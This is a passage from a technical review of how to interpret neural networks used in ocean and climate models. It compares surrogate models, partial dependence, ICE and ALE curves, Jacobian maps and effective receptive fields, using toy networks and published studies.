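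Binning can handle more inputs if physics reduces the number of independent variables. In *Approaching the optimal closure*, Agdestein and Sanderse (2026) asked how well any formula could predict the stress from unresolved turbulence, given the velocity gradient at the same point. The gradient has nine components, but only four independent numbers affected the form of the relationship, because rotating the flow rotates the stress in the same way and because they scaled the gradient to a fixed size. They divided the space of these four numbers into up to 65,536 equal-count bins and fitted seven coefficients in each. Bins with too few samples, which held fewer than 0.1% of all samples, used the coefficients of a larger surrounding bin. The best prediction had a relative error of 43.9%. Three networks with different designs, trained on the same inputs, came within 0.6% to 2.3% of that minimum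 error.

A network that gets below such a floor must be using other information. Agdestein and Sanderse apply this argument to an extra input that describes how turbulent the flow is at the scale of the filter. On a flow more turbulent than any in the training data, the estimated floor was 0.486, and a network with the extra input reached 0.482. They call this direct evidence that the input adds information, but the gap is only 0.004, and refitting the bins to the test flow moved the estimated floor by up to 0.005. The same comparison would work for a network with a wider window if the gap were larger and the floor were estimated from the test flow.

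### Surrogates with wider and wider windows

With many channels, the practical way to estimate the remainder is to train a second network, a surrogate, to predict the first network's output rather than the true flux. The surrogate's only inputs are the values of all the channels at the centre. If it accounts for 70% of the variance of the first network's output on new dates, the estimated remainder is 30%.

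The researcher then trains more surrogates, with windows of 3×3, 5×5 and so on up to the full stencil, and plots the variance they account for against window size. Where the curve levels off, widening the window adds little. The curve describes the network already in use, whereas retraining on the real target with smaller windows, as Gultekin and colleagues did for ocean eddies, shows what another network could learn.

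A poor surrogate exaggerates the remainder. Its mean squared error is the error of the best possible prediction from the window, which is the real remainder, plus the surrogate's mean squared distance from that prediction. This second part comes from the surrogate's poor fit but looks the same as an effect of context. For example, the "extremes only" network outputs C − 3.15 where C is above 3.15 and 0 elsewhere, so its real remainder is zero. But a surrogate that fits a straight line to C would leave more than 99% of the variance in the network's output unexplained. A neural surrogate could also fit poorly, because fewer than one pixel in a thousand has a non-zero output.

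As a check, a surrogate given the full stencil should explain nearly 100% of the variance, because the original network computes its output from exactly those inputs. If it reaches only 93%, a 7% remainder at a smaller window is little evidence that the network uses inputs outside that window. The variance explained should also never fall as the window grows, so a dip is a sign of poor training. It is worth making the surrogates larger and training them longer until the remainder stops shrinking before drawing conclusions from it.

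Correlated neighbours cause the opposite error. The network that averages 11 points in a row gives each of them the same weight, 1/11. Here is how much of its variance the best possible surrogate accounts for with a window centred on the middle point:

| Correlation of the field | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 27% | 45% | 64% | 82% | 100% |
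| exp(−r/5) | 68% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| exp(−r/20) | 91% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row. In the smoothest field, the central value alone accounts for 91% of the output, so the network's predictions on these data are almost local, even though it still uses the outer points to calculate them. Changing the outer points while leaving the centre alone would change the output just as much as in the first row.

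The remainder therefore measures what the network gets from context that the centre doesn't already provide. "Neighbour only" uses nothing but context, yet its remainder falls from 36% to 2% as the correlation between C and N rises from 0.8 to 0.99. For "difference", the same rise in correlation increases the remainder from 90% to 99.5%, because subtraction removes what the two points share. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) similarly splits an input's contribution to the variance into an independent part and a part due to its correlation with other inputs. A low remainder supports replacing the network with a local formula on similar data, but it can't show that the network ignores its neighbours.

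The answer also depends on what the channels at the centre contain. *Neural network-based closure models for large-eddy simulations with explicit filtering* (2024) compares a network that takes the strain rate at one point with another that takes it at 19 points, and notes that the adjacent values could be seen as supplying the gradient of the strain rate. Conversely, a gradient at one point contains information about its neighbours. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, call some of their networks pointwise, but these take velocity gradients calculated from the grid points on either side. In the running example, suppose C − N is an additional input channel. A network that copies this channel to its output has a remainder of 0%, while "difference" has a remainder of 90%, although the two produce identical maps.

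## Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A researcher can test directly whether a network uses a neighbour's value by changing that value, holding the other inputs fixed and running the network again. Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation curves and accumulated local effects (ALE) all work this way. They differ in how far they move the value and in which samples they average over.

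### Setting an input by hand

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, defined the partial dependence of a model on one input as

PD(x) = E[f(x, X₋ⱼ)]

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the inputs except the chosen one. The average runs over the overall distribution of those other inputs, not just over the samples in which the chosen input was near x. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Pick a value x.
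2. Set the chosen input to x in every sample and leave the other inputs as they are.
3. Run the network on the altered samples and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for other values of x.

The three samples used earlier for "difference" have N equal to 0.3, 1.5 and 0.6. Setting C to 1 in all three gives outputs of 0.7, −0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.2. Setting C to 2 gives 1.7, 0.5 and 1.4, which average 1.2. The partial dependence curve therefore rises by 1, because both averages use the same three values of N. The conditional mean curve rises by only 0.2, because it uses different samples at C = 2, with higher values of N.

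Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, leave out the averaging. They draw one curve for each sample i,

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

and call it an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. If the chosen input doesn't interact with the others, the curves all have the same shape and differ only in height.

ICE curves show an effect in "product", which outputs C × Z, that the average hides. The partial dependence on C is c times the average of Z, and Z averages zero, so the partial dependence is zero everywhere. But each sample's ICE curve is a straight line through the origin with slope Z, so the plot shows both rising and falling lines. In the original paper, Friedman wrote that partial dependence completely describes an input's effect if the output is a function of that input times a function of the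 rest. This fails if the second function averages zero, as it does in "product". He also suggested comparing the average with the curves of a few randomly chosen samples, which would catch the problem.

Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained a random forest to predict median home prices in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence on the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the predicted price rose with age in some tracts and fell in others. When they shifted each tract's curve to start from the same point, the differences between the curves reached about 14% of the observed range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested an explanation, as the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

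### Adding up small changes

Apley and Zhu introduced ALE to avoid both the omitted-variable bias of the conditional mean curve and the unrealistic samples that partial dependence creates. For a smooth network the definition is

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant

with the integral running from the lowest value of the input up to x. The average is over samples in which the chosen input really is near z, but it is an average of changes in the output and not of the output itself. In practice, finite steps replace the derivative:

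1. Divide the range of the chosen input into bins.
2. For each sample in a bin, run the network with the chosen input at the bin's lower edge and again with it at the upper edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Suppose the three samples fall in a bin from 0.85 to 1.15. The output of "difference" rises from 0.55 to 0.85 in the first sample, from −0.65 to −0.35 in the second and from 0.25 to 0.55 in the third. Each rise is 0.3, the width of the bin, so the slope is 1. N cancels because the method subtracts two outputs for the same sample, and both use the same N.

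The table compares the methods on all four toy networks, with C as the chosen input.

| Output | Slope of the conditional mean | Slope of partial dependence | ICE curves | Slope of ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N ("neighbour only") | 0.8 | 0 | Horizontal lines at different heights | 0 |
| C − N ("difference") | 0.2 | 1 | Parallel lines with slope 1 | 1 |
| N − 0.8C ("balanced") | 0 | −0.8 | Parallel lines with slope −0.8 | −0.8 |
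| C × Z ("product") | 0 | 0 | Lines through the origin with slope Z | 0 |

In every row, partial dependence and ALE give the effect of changing C alone, except that in "product" the effects cancel. ALE has no ICE curves, but a researcher can plot the spread of the differences within each bin. For "product", the slopes in a bin average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the spread of such local effects to detect interactions.

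The chosen input can also be a point away from the centre. If the network uses only the centre, the curves for all other points are flat, however smooth the field is, so these methods do not make correlation between points look like use of context. They can still make context look unimportant if the network spreads its weight over many points. In a network that averages a 21×21 window, the slope for each point is only 1/441, although 440 of the 441 points are context.

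Neither curve can be computed for the true buoyancy flux. A researcher can average the true flux over the pixels where strain is high, but can't raise the strain at one pixel of a saved simulation and read off the new flux. ALE also discards the average level of the output. So neither method can replace comparing a network's conditional mean with the target's.

### Combinations that never occur

We find the partial dependence at C = 3 by setting C to 3 in every sample, including those with N = −2. In real samples with C = 3, N averages 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of −2 is 7.3 standard deviations below that average and would occur less than once in a trillion such samples.

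Milder mismatches are common. A pair counts as typical here if N is within two standard deviations of its average for that value of C, as it is in 95% of real samples. Among the samples that partial dependence creates, 77% of pairs are typical at C = 0, 63% at C = 1, 34% at C = 2 and 11% at C = 3.

This is not a problem for "difference", which follows the same formula everywhere. But training constrains a network only where there are data. Another network could output C − N plus ten times any amount by which C − N exceeds 3.5. In 100,000 real samples, C − N would almost certainly never exceed 3.5, so this network's outputs would be identical to those of "difference". Its partial dependence at C = 3 would be 5 instead of 3, however, because about 31% of the altered samples trigger the extra term. An ALE curve with narrow bins would keep its slope of 1.

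Apley and Zhu demonstrated the problem with two simulations, both using the layout described earlier, with 200 points close to the line X₂ = X₁. In the first, the target was X₁ + X₂², and they fitted a regression tree, a model that divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts a constant in each. Cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) led to a large tree with 100 rectangles. The ALE curves came close to the true straight line for X₁ and parabola for X₂. The partial dependence on X₁ was much too high at small X₁, because the average included predictions for small X₁ and large X₂, where the tree had no data and greatly overestimated the target. The conditional mean curves were also inaccurate, and were nearly the same for both inputs because each mixed the two effects.

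The second simulation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the target and used a neural network with one layer of ten hidden units. Apley and Zhu generated new data and retrained the network 50 times. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks predicted well. Their cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, and the noise limits even a perfect model to about 0.972. Accuracy on data like the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a partial dependence curve will be reliable.

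Grömping, who prefers partial dependence to ALE, found further evidence of this. She trained two random forests on data with two inputs correlated at −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the target's variance in the training data. But on a grid covering all combinations of the inputs, one had a mean squared error of 336 and the other 133. A correctly specified linear model had an error of 0.04.

Apley and Zhu score the methods by comparing their curves with the function that generated the data. The tree does output those high values in the empty corner, so its partial dependence curve accurately averages the tree's output, but the curve is a poor guide to the function the tree was meant to learn. Whether the curve is wrong depends on whether someone wants to explain the tree or that function.

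The same ambiguity affects their example with real data. They trained a network with ten hidden units to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 11 inputs and 17,393 hours of records. The inputs included temperature and "feeling temperature", which are highly correlated. In the ALE curve, predicted rentals rise with feeling temperature up to about 26 °C and then fall. In the partial dependence curve for the same network, they keep rising above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu trust the ALE curve because few people want to cycle in extreme heat. This is a sensible reason to prefer it as a description of cyclists, but weaker evidence about the network, which may well predict high rentals when given a feeling temperature of 40 °C alongside the other conditions of a January morning.

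### Errors, sample size and cost

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared partial dependence and ALE curves estimated from models with the same curves computed from the function that generated the data. In one test, the function was X₁ + X₂²/2 + X₁X₂ and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. For a well-tuned model made of many small trees, trained on 10,000 samples, the systematic error in the curve for X₁ was about 0.42 with partial dependence and 0.05 with ALE. For a model built from smooth curves and pairwise interactions, a form that suits the true function, the errors were about 0.02 and 0.004. The large error came from combining partial dependence with a model that extrapolates badly.

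ALE needs more data than partial dependence, because each step of the curve uses only the samples in one bin. Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted a tree model and estimated its curves from 250 held-out samples, which left two or three per bin. The variance of the ALE curve for X₁ was 0.53, compared with 0.09 for partial dependence. Training on all 1,250 samples and estimating the curve from those same samples reduced the ALE variance to 0.10. Reusing the training data could add bias, but they found the effect negligible, so they consider reuse safe and often better than relying on a small held-out set. Their tests covered only a few inputs and two types of model, so the advice may not carry over to large networks. With maps, the number of pixels also overstates the amount of data, as it does for conditional means.

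ALE usually takes less computation than partial dependence because it runs the model twice per sample, while partial dependence runs it once per sample for every point on the curve. In the bike example, Apley and Zhu computed an ALE curve in less than a second and a partial dependence curve in about five seconds. For a surface showing two inputs at once, ALE took less than a second and partial dependence took about eight minutes.

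In a convolutional network, altering one pixel also changes the outputs around it. With a 21×21 stencil, pixels altered in the same run have to be at least 11 points apart to keep their effects separate, so altering every pixel of a map once takes 121 runs. ALE needs 242 runs per map, and partial dependence at 60 values needs 7,260. Using a random subset of pixels reduces both numbers.

### How to read an ALE curve

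Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as showing how the output would change if one input moved across its whole range while the others stayed fixed. Such a move would take the sample far outside the data. Each part of the curve describes a small change among the samples in one bin, and adding these changes up is only a convenient way to display them. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* points out that every bin contains different samples.

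The height of the curve can overstate how much the output varies, even when the slope is right. For "difference", the ALE curve climbs from −3 to 3 as C goes from −3 to 3, but the network's output has a standard deviation of only 0.63 and rarely goes beyond ±1.9, because N usually rises with C. If the correlation between C and N were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the output's standard deviation would fall to 0.14, but the ALE curve would not change.

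The shape can mislead too if correlated inputs interact. Consider a network that outputs C × N. Its ICE curves against C are all straight lines, with slope N. Samples with C = c have an average N of 0.8c, so that is the slope of the ALE curve there. Adding up the slopes gives

ALE(c) = 0.4(c² − 1)

This curve is U-shaped, although no individual sample's output follows a U. Partial dependence is flat at zero, and the conditional mean is 0.8c², which has twice the curvature of ALE.

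Apley and Zhu derive this result for any correlation and suggest that the U may be more informative than a flat line, since raising C tends to raise the output where C is positive and lower it where C is negative. They add that the question has little practical importance, because nobody should interpret single-input curves alone when interactions are strong. Grömping objects that the U comes from the interaction and doesn't belong in the curve for one input. In her view, ALE has the same flaw with slopes that the conditional mean has with outputs, and she calls the method defective.

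In Grömping's earlier example, 200 + X₁ − 0.5X₂ + 0.1X₁X₂, the partial dependence on X₂ has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. With a correlation of −0.9, the ALE slope is 0.86 at X₂ = 40, 0.5 at the mean of 50 and 0.14 at 60. These are correct averages for the samples that occur at each value. Where X₂ is 60, for example, X₁ averages 6.4, and −0.5 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 0.14. So ALE does describe the network's response to small changes in the data at hand. But Grömping is right that the ALE curve's bend reflects the correlation as well as the network, so the same network can have different ALE curves in two oceans, just as it can have different conditional means.

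Grömping recommends plotting partial dependence together with ICE curves and marking the actual data point on each curve to show how much of the curve the data support. If two inputs are strongly correlated, she suggests averaging the ICE curves within groups. For C × N, we could sort the samples into quarters by N and draw one line for each quarter, covering only the values of C that occur in that quarter. The slopes would be about −1.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.3. These four short lines show the interaction more clearly than a flat line or a U, and they mostly avoid impossible combinations. Choosing which inputs to group by is harder with a full stencil, which has hundreds of correlated inputs.

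Other researchers are extending or replacing these curves. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives importance scores from ALE, and *NObSP* (2026) uses projections to split a neural network's output into a separate function for each input. For correlated inputs, *NObSP* favours ALE over partial dependence.

### Changing one pixel or a whole channel

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) advises using partial dependence and ICE curves only when inputs are independent, because varying one of several dependent inputs may produce physically implausible combinations. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Setting one pixel to 3 in the middle of a calm region creates a spike one grid point wide, and a network that computes something like a gradient could respond more strongly to this spike than to anything in its training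 data.

ALE makes smaller spikes, but their size depends on the bins. Suppose again that C and N have a correlation of 0.99, so the standard deviation of C given N is 0.14. Moving C across a bin 0.1 wide changes it by 0.7 of that standard deviation, which is plausible. But with the usual equal-count bins, the last of 100 bins for 100,000 pixels runs from about 2.3 to 4.3. Moving C across it is a change of 14 of those standard deviations, which is as unrealistic as any change in partial dependence. Equal-width bins are safer for smooth maps, and maps on a finer grid need narrower bins.

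Even a tiny step changes one pixel without changing its neighbours, and real maps barely vary in that direction. The resulting slope is a property of the network, but we can learn little from it about how much the output varies across real maps.

Changing a whole channel keeps each map smooth but can break the relations between channels. Given the flow at the edges of a region, the maps of vorticity and divergence determine the velocities inside it, which in turn determine the strain. A strain map from another day would therefore be inconsistent with the other two channels. Likewise, a deep winter mixed layer may never occur with the heat flux of a summer afternoon.

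Adding a small constant to the whole channel disturbs the input less, but it measures only the response to the channel's overall level. It raises C and N together, so the output of "difference" doesn't change, while the output of "neighbour only" rises by that constant. The test therefore doesn't detect responses to contrasts between points, which are often the reason for giving a network spatial context.

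The most realistic change would raise C by 1 and let N rise by its usual 0.8. "Difference" would then rise by 0.2, which is the slope of its conditional mean curve. Making the change fully realistic therefore brings back the mixing of effects that partial dependence and ALE were meant to remove.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

No step size can settle this conflict, because the two sides want to explain different things. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

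Janzing and colleagues make a strong case that partial dependence measures an input's causal effect on the model's output. They distinguish a property of the world, such as the strain at some place in the ocean, from the number entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but a user can enter any number, and the program will compute an output from it. The inputs are therefore causes of the output, whatever the causal relations in the ocean. Setting one input by hand breaks its link to the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. The average output after that intervention is the partial dependence.

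Janzing and colleagues apply this argument to SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. SHAP was originally defined with conditional averages, which its software approximated with partial-dependence averages. They argue that the approximation was the right quantity and that trying to improve it was a mistake. Partial dependence also shows no effect for an input the model doesn't use, a property called sensitivity that conditional means lack.

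Behaviour outside the data can also matter. A parameterization running inside a climate model changes the flow that supplies its next inputs. If the model drifts into conditions absent from the data, the network's response to them affects the simulation. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* accepts that such conditions are sometimes worth examining, but argues that examining them should be a deliberate choice and not a side effect of the method. It recommends simulating the expected conditions and computing ALE on those.

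The case for fidelity to the data is that training doesn't teach a network to give sensible outputs for impossible inputs, so an average that includes them may mostly reflect the random starting weights. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) adds that treating fidelity to the model as the default is a value judgement, since people in many applications can't change one input at a time. This is also true in the ocean, where no physical process raises the strain at one grid point and leaves the velocities around it unchanged.

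A plot can be faithful to the model without revealing causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, note that the effect of changing a model's input is still only an association with the outcome. They work out the conditions under which this effect does identify a direct cause, and find that unobserved variables limit such conclusions. If a network learned to use strain as a stand-in for an unmeasured quantity, its partial dependence on strain could be steep even if strain had no effect on the real flux.

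Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and they offer two ways to reduce the conflict. One is to change the model. In their gene experiment, they also trained a model that shares weight among correlated genes. Scores faithful to that model identified the relevant genes about as well as the data-faithful scores had for the sparse model. Training it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the data-faithful scores took six hours.

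Their other suggestion is to rewrite the inputs as independent quantities, for which the two approaches agree. But this replaces the disagreement between methods with a choice of which input to keep, and the slopes depend on that choice. In the running example, we can keep C and replace N with E, the part of the neighbour that the centre doesn't predict. "Difference" then becomes 0.2C − 0.6E, and every method gives C a slope of 0.2. We could equally keep N and replace C with the part of the centre that the neighbour doesn't predict. Every method then gives that part a slope of 1, although the network is the same.

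## Perturbing the inputs of a trained network

An ALE curve shows the network's response to one input, so covering a 21×21 stencil with three channels takes 1,323 curves. Two other kinds of test cover the whole stencil at once, also without changing the network's weights. One calculates the response to a tiny change in each input, and the other rearranges many pixels together and measures the loss of accuracy.

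### Jacobian maps

For one output value f, a Jacobian map shows the derivative

J(channel, position) = ∂f/∂X(channel, position)

at every position in the stencil, with a separate map for each channel. If the value three columns to the east is 0.3, raising the input there by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003.

One backward pass through the network gives all 1,323 derivatives, so the inputs don't have to be changed one at a time. The pass uses backpropagation, which training uses to find how the error depends on each weight by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues assign a gradient of 1 to the chosen output and 0 to all the others, then propagate back to the inputs. Weather forecasters compute such derivatives for physical models with a second program called an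 adjoint model, and *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) notes that backpropagating to the inputs with frozen weights is equivalent to running one.

Derivatives depend on units, so one can't compare a derivative per degree with a derivative per metre per second. Multiplying each derivative by its channel's standard deviation or standardizing the channels before training solves this.

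The next table gives the derivatives for three of the toy networks and for 0.8C + 0.6Z, averaged over the data both as signed values and as absolute values.

| Output | Slope of the conditional mean curve against C | Average derivative for C, N, Z | Average absolute derivative for C, N, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| N ("neighbour only") | 0.8 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.8C + 0.6Z | 0.8 | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 0.8, 0, 0.6 |
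| N − 0.8C ("balanced") | 0 | −0.8, 1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0 |
| C × Z ("product") | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0.8 |

The first two networks have identical conditional mean plots against C, but their Jacobian maps differ on every sample. Like ALE, the maps also avoid the correlation-length trap. (The signed averages are the ones that Stein's lemma equates with joint regression coefficients when the inputs are normal.)

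### The share of squared gradient near the centre

To turn a Jacobian map into a statement about distance, one can calculate how much of it lies in a central window:

share(w) = sum of J² inside the central w×w window ÷ sum of J² over the whole stencil

Gultekin and colleagues used this measure and found a median share of 90% or more within 7×7 points.

If we add a little independent noise of variance σ² to every input, the output has a variance of about σ² times the sum of J², and share(w) is the fraction of that variance due to noise inside the window. But the values in real maps don't vary independently. If the derivative is 1 at the centre of a 21×21 stencil and 0.01 at each of the other 440 points, the central 7×7 window holds 96% of the squared gradient. If a large warm eddy raises every point by 1, however, the output rises by 5.4, and 3.9 of that comes from the 392 points outside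 the window.

So a high share doesn't prove that the outer points are unimportant, because many small derivatives with the same sign can add up on a smooth map. In this example, using absolute values instead of squares lowers the window's share from 96% to 27%. This better shows that the outer points may matter, although absolute values can exaggerate their influence when their derivatives have mixed signs.

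### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues introduced the effective receptive field in 2016, using derivatives to measure each input's effect on the output. They found that this field usually covers only a small part of the stencil.

The reason is the number of paths from an input to the output. Take four layers of width 3 along one row, which give a stencil of nine points. An input at either end can reach the output by only one path, since it has to move one point towards the centre at every layer. The number of paths for the nine points is

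1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1

If all the weights are equal and the network is linear, the derivatives are proportional to these counts. With more layers the counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of width k its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With ten layers of width 3, the stencil has 21 points and the effective field has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With forty layers, these rise to 81 and 5.2. The stencil grows linearly with the number of layers, while the effective field grows with the square root. Luo, Li and colleagues derived the same square-root growth for random weights, where the bell curve describes the variance of the derivatives. In their experiments, the size of the field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

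An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline. For the layers that Gultekin and colleagues used on their finest grid, the random-weight calculation gives about 61% of the expected squared gradient within the central 7×7 points, which are only 11% of the stencil. A good part of the concentration they measured would be present before training.

Training can widen a network's effective field or make it more concentrated. When Luo, Li and colleagues trained a network with a stencil of 505×505 pixels to label street scenes, the diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels. In *OCTOPUS* (2026), which uses a different type of image network that passes information along eight directions, the field started diffuse and became sharper and more concentrated. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) reports that one model's field stayed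 local after training, even though its design connects every point to every other point.

Correlations in the data explain some of this. Networks that remove noise from images respond mostly to pixels near the one they are restoring. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional layers. The paper concludes that the pattern comes from correlations between pixels and not from the convolutional design.

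For normally distributed images, *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the Jacobian of the best denoiser as

J = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean image, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. We can apply this to two pixels with the correlation of C and N, 0.8. If the noise variance is 0.1, the restored centre has a derivative of 0.81 with respect to the noisy centre and 0.14 with respect to the neighbour. If the noise variance is 1, the derivatives are 0.40 and 0.24. The noisier the centre, the more the neighbour helps. Without any correlation the neighbour's derivative would be zero at every noise level. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found the same trend in a trained network, where the patch needed to capture a given percentage of the sensitivity grew with the noise.

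The effective field can also differ from point to point within one network. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) examined a network that smooths images while keeping their edges. The network's effective field was small at strong edges for every smoothing setting, but grew with the amount of smoothing away from edges. An average over all points would describe neither case well. An ocean network might also behave differently at fronts and in calm water, so separate averages are worth computing.

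Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) found in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* that the size of the receptive field did not account for the accuracy of image classifiers, so a wide field isn't evidence of a good network. They also found "dead" pixels inside the field that contributed almost nothing to the output.

Published sizes are hard to compare because researchers draw the boundary in different places. Luo, Li and colleagues counted pixels above 4.55% of the central value, while *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) counted those above 1% of the maximum. Here are the results of four rules for the same bell-shaped map, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each direction:

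| Rule | Radius in grid points |
|---|---|
| Circle holding 90% of the squared gradient | 7.6 |
| Circle holding 95% of the absolute gradient | 12.2 |
| Points above 4.55% of the central value | 12.4 |
| Points above 1% of the central value | 15.2 |

### Separating internal tides from slower motions

Wang and colleagues trained a network to take a snapshot of the sea surface and estimate the part of its height caused by internal tides, a task for which distant context should help. Internal tides are waves inside the ocean, created when tidal currents flow over underwater ridges. As they travel, they bend and scatter in the slower "balanced" motions, the currents and eddies that last for weeks or months. Internal tides and balanced motions both raise and lower the sea surface, but in the simulation that Wang and colleagues used, the internal tides' effect was around a hundred times smaller.

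The network is a U-Net, which repeatedly halves the resolution of its maps and then restores it. Four rounds of halving give a stencil of about 200×200 points. The grid spacing is 4 km, so the stencil is about 800 km across, which is about the width of a meander in the simulated jet.

To measure the effective field, Wang and colleagues used the version of the network that takes only sea surface height:

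1. They chose output points on a lattice, five grid points apart.
2. At each one, they backpropagated from the output to every input pixel and took the absolute value of the derivative.
3. They averaged these maps over 30 test snapshots and over the network's two outputs, which describe different phases of the tide. Taking absolute values first kept positive and negative derivatives from cancelling.
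4. They found the smallest circle around the output point that held 95% of the total.

In the jet region, the radius averaged 78 points, or 312 km. A circle of that radius covers a little under half the area of the stencil. If the network were equally sensitive to the whole stencil, the radius would be about 120 points. So the effective field is smaller than the stencil but far larger than a few neighbouring points.

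Wang and colleagues call the measure heuristic because it describes the response only to infinitesimal changes. To test directly whether distant context improves the predictions, they trained two shallower networks with only two rounds of halving. One used dilated convolutions, which space out the points of a window so that it covers a larger area with the same number of weights. The two networks had nearly the same number of weights, 4.5% more than the main network.

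| Network | Stencil | Width | Correlation with the true tide | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | about 200×200 | 800 km | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Shallow, with dilation | 68×68 | 272 km | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Shallow, without dilation | 44×44 | 176 km | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The two shallow networks have the same depth, so comparing them shows the effect of stencil width more cleanly. Widening the stencil from 176 to 272 km raised R² by 0.05, and the results varied little when Wang and colleagues retrained each network five times. The main network, with an 800 km stencil, raised R² by only another 0.02. It is also deeper, so that gain may not come from the wider stencil.

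The two measurements differ because they correspond to the first two meanings of "use". Points 78 away affect the main network's output, but a new network that reaches about 34 points in each direction predicts almost as well, perhaps because nearer points carry much of the same information as the distant ones.

### Is the sensitivity physically right?

A Jacobian map describes the network, which may predict well and still respond to the wrong things. Testing this requires the true derivatives, which are rarely available. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used an adjoint model of a simulation to obtain them for a fluid heated from below. They trained four networks of different designs to forecast the flow, and all four did well, with average relative errors below about 0.12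 after 100 steps.

They then calculated how the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead depended on the earlier temperatures and velocities. In the simulation, this sensitivity formed a band upstream of the target, along the side of a plume that later moved into it. One network, IFactFormer-RB, reproduced the band fairly well. Its maps had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the simulation's (1 is a perfect match in pattern) and a relative error of about 0.6. The other three networks' maps had similarities between 0.3 and 0.5 and errors of 1.4 to 2, which is worse than the error of 1 that a blank map would have had.

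Models with more accurate forecasts did not reliably have better sensitivity maps. The Swin Transformer had the second-lowest forecast error, but its maps were no better than those of the least accurate model.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues also made finite changes to the initial conditions and reran the networks. Each network's derivatives closely predicted its response to these changes. The maps therefore accurately showed how the networks behaved, even though that behavior did not match the fluid's. These tests also address the caveat that Wang and colleagues raised, at least for this problem and this range of amplitudes.

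The same difficulty arises in weather forecasting. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a comparison of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather, with a conventional model. GraphCast's sensitivities were spurious at the location of the perturbation, lacked the expected structure upstream, and were about ten times too large for moisture. An effective field calculated from such derivatives would show where the network is sensitive, but would be poor evidence about the distances that matter in the atmosphere.

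### Scrambling one scale at a time

Orzechowski and colleagues wanted to know which spatial scales their sandpile network used to recognise states that precede an extreme avalanche. Each state is a square grid of side L in which a site holds either one grain or none. The researchers used the images with equal numbers of grains and left the trained network unchanged throughout the test:

1. Divide each test image into square blocks of side ℓ.
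2. Scatter the grains of each block at random over the sites of that block.
3. Run the network on the scrambled images and calculate its AUC, which is ½ for guessing.
4. Calculate the share of the network's advantage over chance that has been lost.
5. Repeat with larger blocks.

For example, suppose a row of eight sites reads 1101 0010 and the blocks are four sites long. After scrambling, it might read 0111 1000. The first block still has three grains and the second still has one, so scrambling preserves the difference in grain count between the blocks but randomizes the arrangement inside each one.

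The lost share is

F(ℓ/L) = (AUC₀ − AUC_ℓ) ÷ (AUC₀ − ½)

where AUC₀ is the result on intact images and AUC_ℓ the result after scrambling in blocks of side ℓ. F is 0 if scrambling does no harm and 1 if it reduces the network to guessing. If the AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.683, for instance, F would be 0.183 ÷ 0.366 = 0.5.

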